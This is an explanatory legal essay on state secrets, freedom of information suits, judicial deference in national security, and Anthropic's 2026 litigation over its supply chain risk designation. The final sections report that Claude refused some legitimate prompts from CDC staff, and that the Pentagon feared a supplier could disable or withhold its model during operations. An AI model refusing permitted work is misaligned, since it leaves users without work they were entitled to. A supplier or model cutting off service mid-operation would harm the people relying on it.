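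In *The Shadow of State Secrets* (2010), Laura Donohue looked beyond published opinions and counted more than 100 cases between 2001 and 2009 in which the government had invoked the privilege. Many were ordinary business disputes involving military contractors, including patent and contract cases. That matters for AI because contractors own much of the technology. Daniel Cassman's *Keep It Secret, Keep It Safe* (2015), which Goitein cites on this point, also supports the view that claims rose noticeably after September 11.

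Chesney and Donohue can both be right, because the number of claims may have grown while the kind of case stayed the same. Published opinions also leave out claims that no judge ruled on because the plaintiff settled or gave up.

Success rates are even harder to pin down, because a judge may uphold the claim for some documents and let the case continue. But the government usually succeeds. Goitein finds that judges typically promise to be sceptical and then defer. In 2014 a judge refused to dismiss a challenge to the no-fly list despite a state secrets claim. The Federation of American Scientists' *Court Denies Motion to Dismiss State Secrets Case* at first described this as apparently the first such refusal. The Federation then issued a correction because there had been an earlier one.

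### The "double black box"

The secret files may not explain an AI system's recommendation, even to people who are allowed to see them. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls this the "double black box". She explains in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that classification already hides national security decisions from outsiders, and that AI systems often can't show their users how they reached a recommendation. Her example is the Pentagon's use of computer vision to search drone footage for threats.

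The accident report in *Reynolds* described what had gone wrong with the plane, so any judge who read it could have understood it. But if a targeting model mistakes a school for a barracks, there may be no document that explains why, and a judge could not find the reason by reading the billions of numbers inside the model. Plaintiffs should instead ask for test results, known error rates, instructions to users, and logs of what officers saw and how long they took to approve it. A judge can assess this evidence without fully understanding the model, much as Judge Winmill assessed Idaho's budget formula through its data.

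Deeks does not expect much from courts. In a 2026 lecture reported in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), she said that judges have to wait for someone to sue and then defer heavily to the government. Most of her proposals therefore concern Congress and the agencies. She suggests a statute, modelled on the one for covert action, that would require the president to approve high-risk uses of AI. She also proposes requiring agencies to report such uses to Congress, banning AI from nuclear command, and creating a joint congressional committee on AI with its own expert staff. Inside the government, she wants a review process for high-risk tools and an independent board of experts who can see classified information.

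Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, finds the proposals useful but points out that the covert action model is designed for separate, identifiable operations. An AI system that supports commanders may run all day, so Congress would have to decide which of its outputs count as reportable events. Patel also doubts that technology companies will restrain agencies they are trying to sell to. She suggests publishing unclassified summaries of the lists of high-impact AI systems that a 2024 presidential memorandum required agencies to keep.

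An oversight board also cannot be more independent than its members. The existing model, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump removed three of its members.

These proposals could help plaintiffs indirectly by letting them sue when a required signature or safety test is missing. But unless Congress required publication, the government could claim secrecy, as the Navy did in Hawaii, and refuse to reveal whether anything was missing.

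### Freedom of information suits

Freedom of information suits avoid the standing problem, and one of them opened a federal commission on AI to public scrutiny. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to recommend how the United States should develop AI for defence. The commission met mostly in private. EPIC asked for its records in 2019 and then sued.

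The commission argued that it was not an "agency" under the Freedom of Information Act. Judge Trevor McFadden ruled in December 2019 that it was. In June 2020 he held that it also had to follow a separate law that requires advisory committees to hold open meetings and give the public access to their documents. The commission began holding public meetings and publishing its papers well before it issued its final report in March 2021.

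EPIC won because a judge could decide what kind of body the commission was from the statute that created it. The commission also only gave advice and operated no weapons. But someone who asks the Pentagon for Maven's error rates will face the exemption for classified records. The Supreme Court had held that judges could not question an agency's decision to classify a record. In 1974 Congress gave judges the power to examine classified records privately, but they usually accept a detailed statement from the agency instead. An agency may even refuse to confirm that a record exists.

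Suppliers' secrets are another obstacle. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made it easier for agencies to withhold business information that a company keeps private. Test results a company gave the Pentagon in confidence may therefore stay secret even if unclassified. Requests for contracts, training manuals or privacy assessments have a better chance of succeeding, and these documents can show who used a system and for what.

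### Unclassified records and private review by judges

When a suit challenges a formal decision, the administrative record can make up for some of this secrecy, as it did for WuXi AppTec. The record also helped the scholars who sued over cancelled humanities grants, but only after a judge ordered a fuller one. A company contesting a security label, as Anthropic did, at least starts with the agency's stated reasons.

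A court may have no record to review if there was no formal decision, as when an analyst follows a model's suggestion. Agencies can also classify the important part of a record, as the Pentagon did with its reasons for listing DJI. A plaintiff can then ask the judge to read the classified version privately.

Goitein makes a good case for private review by a judge. A judge may not know whether a fact would help an enemy, but can tell whether a document contains that fact and whether officials could black it out. In its *Fazaga* reply brief, the government argues that other laws allowing judges to see secrets are different. For example, prosecutors can drop a criminal case to protect a secret, but the government can't drop a lawsuit that somebody else has brought. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that secrets leak when a judge reads them.

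The weakness of private review is that the judge hears only the government's explanation of an AI test, and nobody who knows the subject points out what the test left out. American courts do know how to include the other side, since lawyers with security clearances see classified evidence when they represent Guantánamo prisoners who challenge their detention. From 2008 to 2016 members of Congress proposed several bills to make judges examine state secrets claims more thoroughly, but none became law.

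### Leaks

A leaked document can provide the missing evidence, but only if the government admits that it is real. The ACLU could use the leaked Verizon order because officials acknowledged it within days and declassified parts of the programme. Without that admission, the government could have argued, as it later did in *Zubaydah*, that confirming the information would itself do harm.

In 2004 the Treasury Department accidentally gave a classified record to lawyers for the Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, a charity whose American branch was based in Oregon. The record apparently showed that the government had listened to their calls. They sued, and in 2007 the Ninth Circuit ruled that they could not use the document or even describe it from memory. They then won in the trial court with public evidence, including speeches by officials. In 2012 the appeals court reversed that decision because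 Congress had not allowed such damages claims against the government.

Leakers also take most of the risk. Someone who gives a journalist a classified test report on a targeting system may go to prison, while an employee who takes the same report to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee has some legal protection. Plaintiffs usually won't get the report that way, but the resulting investigation may produce an unclassified summary, which they can cite without permission.

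## How far judges defer on national security

A plaintiff who gets the evidence can still lose, because the judge may trust the government's view of it. How far judges defer depends on the issue in dispute. They defer most to officials' assessments of threats, and they give officials a lot of room to choose a response. They defer much less on what a statute means, and the Supreme Court says it does not defer at all on what the First Amendment means.

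How far a judge defers to the military depends heavily on how the lawyer frames a claim about AI. The judge will probably defer if the complaint is that a targeting model makes too many mistakes, but has much less reason to defer if the complaint is that nobody ran a test Congress required.

### Threats and predictions

Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a Navy facility in Washington state that repaired Trident nuclear submarines. In 1983 the Navy denied him a security clearance because of convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, two older convictions he had not disclosed, and past drinking problems. He lost the job without a clearance and appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases. The question became whether the board could review the Navy's reasons.

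In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the substance of a decision to deny a security clearance. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that a clearance decision is a prediction about how someone will behave, and that an "outside nonexpert body" could not review that prediction or decide how much error was acceptable in making it.

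The dispute in *Egan* was only about what a statute allowed one executive agency to do to another. But Blackmun added that "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", courts are reluctant to intrude in military and security affairs, and lawyers have quoted the second half of that sentence ever since. Louis Fisher of the Law Library of Congress reviewed more than 180 rulings that interpreted *Egan* and concluded that some had read it much too broadly, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2009). One court held in 1993 that the normal presumption in favour of judicial review does not apply to national security. The first half of Blackmun's sentence could matter for AI, because if Congress enacts the human-judgment standard in the Senate's draft defence bill, a challenger can argue that Congress has "provided otherwise".

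The Court went further in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). It is a crime to give "material support", including training, to a foreign group that the State Department has listed as terrorist. The plaintiffs wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) to settle disputes peacefully under international law and to petition the United Nations. The Court ruled 6 to 3 that the government could ban this. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, wanted specific evidence that such lessons would help terrorists. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that conclusions in this field often rest on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence", and relied partly on a State Department official's affidavit. He suggested the PKK might use negotiations to buy time before new attacks.

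Roberts also rejected the government's reading of the First Amendment and applied a stricter test than it had asked for. This did little to help the plaintiffs, because the government can easily pass a strict test when the judge accepts its account of the facts. Cole (2013), who had argued the case for the plaintiffs, thought the Court had retreated dramatically from its own free speech principles.

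The most recent major case involved TikTok, which uses an algorithm to choose what its users see. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the app, which had 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner ByteDance sold the US operation. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the app's user data because it had better ways to spy. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law without a dissent. It held that Congress's prediction that China might demand the data only had to be a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, even if China had never asked for it. Chemerinsky criticized the justices in the ABA Journal for not testing whether the threat was real. The government then put off enforcing the law for about a year while it arranged a sale, which makes the danger look less urgent than its lawyers had suggested.

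In TikTok v. Garland, the Supreme Court refused to consider classified evidence that the government had filed and TikTok's lawyers could not see. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this in a separate opinion. If other judges do the same, the government will have to defend an AI programme using only facts it is willing to publish.

### The choice of response

TikTok also proposed milder measures, such as disclosure rules, limits on data sharing and a negotiated security agreement. The Court replied that a law that does not target the content of speech can stand even if a less restrictive measure would be adequate, as long as the law is not "substantially broader than necessary".

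Judges show similar restraint when they decide whether to stop a military activity. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on the Navy's use of sonar in training off California, although the sonar may have harmed whales. The Court gave great weight to senior officers' statements that crews needed realistic practice. A group seeking an injunction against a military AI system should expect similar statements from officers who use it.

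The weakest review came in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018). As a candidate, Trump had called for a ban on Muslims entering the country. In office he restricted entry from several countries, most of them mainly Muslim, and the administration justified this with a worldwide assessment of how well governments share information about travellers. The Court ruled 5 to 4 for Trump. It considered his statements but asked only whether the policy was plausibly related to the stated security aim. Almost any AI system for screening visa applicants would pass that test. But *Hawaii* concerned foreigners seeking to enter the country, and plaintiffs in other kinds of case argue that it should not apply to them.

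### What a security statute means

From 1984 to 2024, judges also deferred to agencies on questions of law, accepting an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute as long as it was reasonable. Courts cited *Chevron*, the case that set this rule, more than 18,000 times in those forty years, according to *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025). The Supreme Court ended the rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

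*Loper Bright* made no exception for security statutes, but it may change less there than elsewhere. Just Security's *Foreign Affairs Deference After Chevron*, written soon after the decision, predicted only "ripples", because the Court had long given weight to the executive's views on foreign affairs. The Court also accepted that Congress can leave a decision to an agency, for instance by letting it do what it finds "appropriate". Many security statutes are written that way, and a judge then only checks that the agency stayed within its limits. Huang (2026) argues that courts should nonetheless use *Loper Bright* to rein in the Treasury office that runs sanctions, which has interpreted its statutes broadly with little interference from judges.

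The best test so far is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, citing threats that included illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held, 6 to 3, that the act does not authorise tariffs, so the justices could rule against him without deciding whether the emergencies were real. In 2020, judges similarly blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok because it went beyond the same act. The government won the second TikTok case because Congress had passed a law targeting the app.

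The Supreme Court has not settled whether the major questions doctrine has an exception for foreign policy and national security. Under that doctrine, judges presume that Congress does not hand over decisions of great economic and political importance unless it does so explicitly. In *Learning Resources*, only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. They refused to make such an exception, but three justices are too few to settle the question.

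Plaintiffs' best argument is often about whether the facts meet a legal definition. In reviewing the lists of Chinese military companies, the D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's facts about state support for DJI but still required a reason for each part of the definition.

### When the stated reason is false

In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the census, saying the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed he had wanted the question from early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court agreed that Ross had the power to add the question and that the evidence could support doing so. It still ruled against him, 5 to 4, because his explanation "seems to have been contrived". The administration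 dropped the question.

Chief Justice Roberts wrote both this opinion and the one in *Hawaii* a year earlier, and they are hard to reconcile. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* proposes that a judge ask:

- Did officials make an operational decision, such as which software to use, or did they impose a penalty?
- Does the penalty fit the danger that the statute addresses?
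- Does the record support the stated reason or contradict it?

Under this test, the Pentagon could stop using a company's model for almost any reason but would have to justify punishing the company. The two courts that have heard Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon differed on how far to defer.

Some district judges already reason this way. Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to restore the security clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers, after finding that it had revoked the clearance in retaliation for his work. Other judges blocked executive orders that used clearances and contracting bans against law firms that had represented the president's opponents. *Egan* seems to weigh against these rulings, but in *Webster v. Doe*, decided the same year, the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims even though the statute left dismissals to the agency's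 director. The government appealed the law-firm rulings, and a higher court may read *Egan* more broadly.

Justice Clarence Thomas objected in the census case that political opponents can always accuse officials of bad faith. He has a point, because most important decisions have several motives and a hostile lawyer can usually find a bad one. The greater weakness of a pretext claim is that it depends on officials carelessly revealing their motives. Ross's staff left emails, and Trump attacked Zaid in public. An official with the same motive who kept quiet about it would probably have won.

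### A chance to answer

A court can also require fair procedure without questioning the security judgment. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, in or near restricted airspace that the Navy used. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases, objected, and President Barack Obama ordered Ralls to sell. The statute governing these reviews barred courts from reviewing the president's decision.

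In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that Congress had not barred Ralls's claim about procedure. The court also held that before taking the company's property, the government had to tell Ralls about the decision, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. Even so, Ralls sold its wind farms after a settlement.

Someone whom an AI system has labelled a threat could ask for the same things Hesai did when it challenged its place on the Chinese companies list. They would need to show that the label deprived them of liberty or property in the constitutional sense, which a foreigner applying for a first visa usually can't do.

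### What the win rates show

Researchers have tried to measure deference by counting how often the government loses. Sunstein (2008), in *Judging National Security Post-9/11*, studied federal appeals court rulings on national security after the September 2001 attacks and found that judges ruled against the government in about 15 percent of them. He considered that low, but not low enough to suggest a general rule of deference. The rate did not rise over time. Republican and Democratic appointees differed about as much as they do in other areas of law.

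Sunstein also found no sign that judges voted differently depending on which party had appointed their colleagues on the panel. *Trading Liberties for Security*, a study of search-and-seizure appeals from 1978 to 2008, looked at colleagues' sex instead and found that it mattered. Male judges on all-male panels became more deferential after the attacks, and the shift was smaller when a woman sat on the panel.

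In *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (2005), Epstein, Ho and colleagues tested the common belief that the justices defer to the government in wartime. They took 3,344 civil rights and liberties cases from the 1941 to 2001 terms and recorded whether the Court heard each one during a war. A direct comparison would have been misleading, because most of the wartime cases came before a more liberal Court, and the person claiming a right had more often lost in the lower court. So they matched wartime cases with peacetime ones that were similar in the lower court's ruling, the justices' politics, the date and the amount of press coverage.

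In cases that had nothing to do with the war, people claiming a right were about 10 percentage points less likely to win in wartime. The drop was 13 points in First Amendment cases and 8 in criminal procedure cases. Cases that arose from the war itself, such as disputes over the draft or courts martial, showed no detectable effect. Epstein and her co-authors suggest that in these cases the justices stop weighing liberty against security and ask whether Congress authorised what the president did. They admit they built this explanation from the same data, so the results don't independently confirm it. *Learning Resources* fits the explanation well.

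The finding about war cases is weaker than it sounds. It rests on 62 matched cases, and the estimate has a standard error of about 12 points, so the researchers could easily have missed a 10-point drop. They also measured only how deference changed between war and peace, so if the justices sided with the government in nine out of ten military cases in both periods, this method would show no effect.

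Every study of this kind has a deeper problem, called selection, because it counts only disputes that reached a judgment. People with hopeless claims mostly don't sue, and the government often backs down when it expects to lose. The distortion can be large. In bid protests, for example, protesters get some relief far more often than they win a decision. If judges had become far more deferential after 2001, lawyers would have brought only their strongest claims, and the government might still have lost 15 percent of the time. Sunstein's steady rate therefore doesn't show that judges were as willing to rule against the government as before.

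The government also chooses which of its losses to appeal. A recent count by the group Court Accountability, reported by the legal news site Above the Law, found that the Trump administration won 41 percent of its cases in district courts, 45 percent in appeals courts and 84 percent at the Supreme Court. The figures cover all subjects, and many of the Supreme Court wins were emergency requests that the government had picked. Epstein and Posner's *The End of Supreme Court Deference to the President?* found that presidents won nearly two-thirds of their Supreme Court cases between the 1932 and 2015 terms, though the two counts may not include the same kinds of case.

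Epstein, Ho and their colleagues scored the facts of police search cases over 32 terms to check whether the government brings more extreme cases in wartime, and found no clear difference. But nobody can score the lawsuits that people decided not to file, and there are probably many of these in disputes over secret surveillance or targeting.

### The case for deference and the case against it

The main argument for deference is that officials know more than judges do. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, Roberts pointed out that most judges do not "begin the day with briefings" on new threats. Officials can also act in hours, while a lawsuit takes years. Voters can remove a president who misjudges a threat, but not a federal judge. Wrongly stopping a screening programme can also do more harm than wrongly allowing it, because an attack might follow, while the government could later compensate people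 the programme harmed.

These are good reasons for caution, but each has a weakness. The line about briefings comes from *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), in which the Court ruled for the Guantánamo prisoners anyway. Voters can't punish a mistake in a programme they have never heard of. Compensation is rarely paid, because the government is immune from so many claims.

Davenport argues in *Executive Control of Official Facts and the Limits of Constitutional Accountability* that agencies produce the intelligence assessments, the statistical models and the record that a court reviews. A judge who defers to officials on all of these is checking the government against its own account.

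In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court deferred to the military's claim that Japanese Americans were a danger and upheld their removal from the West Coast. The Justice Department had reports from other agencies that contradicted the military's claims but did not tell the Court. A federal judge overturned Fred Korematsu's conviction in 1984 for that reason.

Judges can notice that a reason doesn't fit the facts without knowing more than generals, because they test explanations in every kind of case. In February 2026, a federal judge in Oregon did this with immigration arrests and found a pattern of arrests made without warrants or the individual assessments the law requires. On balance, deference is easier to defend when an expert has actually made a prediction about an enemy than when the judge is asked to assume that someone did.

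### Systems the government can't explain

An intelligence analyst can usually explain why they flagged someone as a threat, but officials who rely on an AI model may not be able to. Lawyers will draw opposite conclusions from this about how far judges should defer.

The government can argue that a judge is even less qualified to assess the model than its own engineers are. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a nuclear waste case, the Supreme Court said that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. In the TikTok case, the Court said it should be cautious about new technologies with "transformative capabilities".

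A challenger can argue that the reason for deference is missing if an officer simply accepted a model's score, because nobody with expertise judged that particular person. Blackmun wrote in *Egan* that people with the necessary expertise must make predictions about security risks, and Roberts deferred to "informed judgment". The agency must also explain its decision, and saying that a model flagged someone explains very little. In the DJI case, the D.C. Circuit refused to fill a similar gap in the Pentagon's explanation.

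The challenger has the better argument when the agency can offer only the model's output. But it would be a mistake for courts to reject every system that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because they could see that it did. An agency could similarly defend a model by showing that it works in tests under realistic conditions.

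Judges can also check a system's test results. Suppose a system screens a million visa holders, of whom 100 are dangerous. It catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. That 1 percent is 9,999 people, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags are dangerous. A judge can see without a security clearance that a flag alone is weak evidence that a person is dangerous.

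The government would reply that *Egan* leaves the acceptable margin of error to the agency. The agency may well be entitled to investigate 9,999 harmless people to find 90 dangerous ones. But it can't have accepted a margin of error that it never measured. Idaho, for example, never checked how many disability budgets its software had set too low. A judge could reasonably ask whether the agency knew its error rate and took it into account, and then defer to the agency on how many errors to tolerate.

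Agencies can avoid these questions by describing the software as advisory, because a judge would then defer to the person who used it. The plaintiff's best response is to ask how often that person disagreed with the system. The government had no good answer to that question in the case over the cancelled humanities grants.

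## Anthropic v. Department of War: one dispute before two courts

In March 2026 the US government formally declared the AI company Anthropic a risk to national security, after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its model, Claude. Anthropic sued in two courts. A trial judge in California ruled in August that the government had broken the law, and four weeks later an appeals court in Washington ruled that it had not. Both rulings can still be appealed.

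### The two limits

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later released Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon also cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting.

Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always barred "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. These two limits existed only in the contract, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the feature could not block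 anything.

Anthropic also influences Claude's behaviour by training its models to follow written principles and to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. A model might therefore refuse something the contract allows, or do something the contract forbids. The two courts disagree partly because they give different weight to the contract and the training.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

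The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a supplier having any say in how the military uses its product. In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every AI contract. The government argues that Congress and the president decide what the military may do, and that a company's terms of service should not add restrictions beyond those in the law.

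### From a deadline to a designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he would designate the company a supply chain risk unless it accepted the clause by 5 pm on 27 February. He also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

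On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, that would have stopped an airline that carries troops from using Claude to answer customer emails.

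The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk assessment on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here". By then US forces were reportedly using Claude in the campaign against Iran.

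### Why there were two lawsuits

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Both let him exclude a supplier if he determines in writing that this is necessary to reduce a supply chain risk and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. They differ in other ways:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | In the defence act for 2011 | In 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
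| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Advance notice to the supplier | Not in the statute | Required, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Where to sue | District court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in separate courts because only the D.C. Circuit can review action taken under the 2018 law behind the § 4713 designation. The company took that designation directly to the D.C. Circuit. On 9 March it sued in California over the § 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity. It had to win both cases to get back into Pentagon systems.

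The two courts' first orders went in opposite directions. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction in California that restored the situation as it was before 27 February. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and left it free to switch suppliers by lawful means. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges held that Anthropic had not met the strict requirements for a stay. They heard full argument on 19 May.

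After these orders, Anthropic could not get Pentagon contracts but could still work with other agencies. The trade news site MeriTalk reported that defence contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the April order a "resounding victory for military readiness".

### What counts as a supply chain risk

In her summary judgment of 27 August, Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the older definition. She reasoned that an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system acts covertly, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Senate report on the law described a fear of counterfeit parts and malicious code. The government argued that Anthropic's hostility made it likely to commit sabotage if it didn't get its way. Lin found no basis for that prediction in the record. She wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary because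 it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

The newer definition produced the opposite result in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that "any person" can include a loyal American company. The majority read "manipulate" a product as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and "deny" a function as "to decline to grant or allow" it, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the opinion. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain requests, which denies the military some of the product's functions. Katsas accepted that the company probably had "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant.

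Anthropic had replied that it has no back door into Claude and no remote "kill switch". Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems that stay "trapped in amber".

The best support for the majority is the difference in wording between the two statutes. In 2018 Congress could have copied the older definition, but it wrote "any person" instead of "adversary" and "manipulate" instead of "subvert", and it attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs. The majority could therefore say it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law.

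Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, using the same rules for reading statutes and the law's history. A general phrase at the end of a list usually covers only things like those before it. "Otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read it as covering deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Krumins and Ligon's summary in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reports that she thought Anthropic did fall within the definition. That appears to be a mistake, since the passages quoted in other accounts say the opposite.

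Henderson also warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so every one of them "manipulates" its product in the majority's sense. Whether a supplier counts as a risk then depends on the secretary's judgment that exclusion is necessary, which the majority reviewed lightly. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, complained that the court had turned a defence against foreign espionage into a way to pressure contractors. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind.

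The government has a good answer on the question of purpose, though. If software refuses an order in the middle of an operation, the soldiers relying on it are in the same danger whether the supplier is a spy or a company acting on principle. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) made this argument in the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. It said that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

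### Whether the evidence showed a danger

Both designations relied on Michael's memo. He gave several reasons for distrusting Anthropic:

- It insisted on terms that limited the military more than the law did.
- It could alter Claude's guardrails and the model itself.
- It wanted what he called an approval role in operations.
- One of its executives had questioned a contractor about using Claude in a sensitive operation abroad.
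- It had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

Lin found almost nothing in the record to support the technical fears. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The model does not change by itself, and the company can only offer a new version, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Michael had told the court on 17 March that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later, his second declaration dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions.

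The "approval role" was also more limited than the phrase suggests. Michael explained that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic had said the Pentagon could call it in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. This is the most sympathetic part of the government's complaint, because a commander who has to phone a company for permission during a battle has good reason to object, even if Anthropic might call the arrangement flexible.

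The operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to press reports that Anthropic filed. The D.C. Circuit majority considered the episode important because it left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended". Michael wrote that it raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Lin noted that nobody had established what the executive was worried about, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

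The D.C. Circuit majority also wrote that Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once. In the best-documented example, from 2025, the ordinary commercial version refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with them to fix this. The incident shows that training can interfere with government work, but it is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for different customers.

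The two courts focused on partly different risks. Lin focused on sabotage of a model already in use, for which the government had very little evidence. Katsas focused on future versions and on uncertainty, which is a reasonable concern because testers can't try every situation that will arise in war. But the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic stood out because it refused the clause, and perhaps because it said so in public.

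Lin also thought the government's behaviour contradicted its stated fear. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national defence a few days before he called it a danger. Michael was still close to a deal the day after the designation. In April the government began discussing work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly started using it. The government could reply that officials can want a product and still distrust the company that makes it. The Defense Production Act would also have let the Pentagon have Claude without the limits it objected to. These points explain the interest in Mythos less well, because it came from the same supplier after the designation.

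Lin found only a boilerplate statement from Hegseth that no "less intrusive measures" were available, and nothing in the file that discussed any. The obvious alternative was to end the contract and buy from another company. The government argued that this would not remove Claude from products that other contractors sell to the Pentagon. That is a serious point, but Michael had not mentioned it in his memo. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted Hegseth's preference for "a clean break" over examining every contractor's use of Claude.

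### Retaliation or a failed negotiation

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its speech. Both courts agreed that Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety was protected and that the designation hurt the company, but they disagreed about whether the speech caused the designation.

Katsas relied on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and throughout 2024 and 2025 the Pentagon kept giving it more work. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon went on negotiating. It acted only when Anthropic rejected the clause. Hegseth's post about "sanctimonious rhetoric" did not change Katsas's view, because he read it as mainly about access to the models. "The nub of this dispute was contractual", Katsas wrote in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk”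 Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

Lin started from the same dates but focused less on Anthropic's years of advocacy than on its decision to take this dispute to the public in early 2026. She found no mention of a supply chain risk in the file until the press had reported the disagreement. Michael wrote that Anthropic's risk level rose partly because it was using the talks for "public relations" and had become hostile "through the press". Lin called this direct evidence of motive. Hegseth and Trump had also announced the punishment on social media before anyone had done the formal assessment, which she thought made sense only as a way to make an example of the company.

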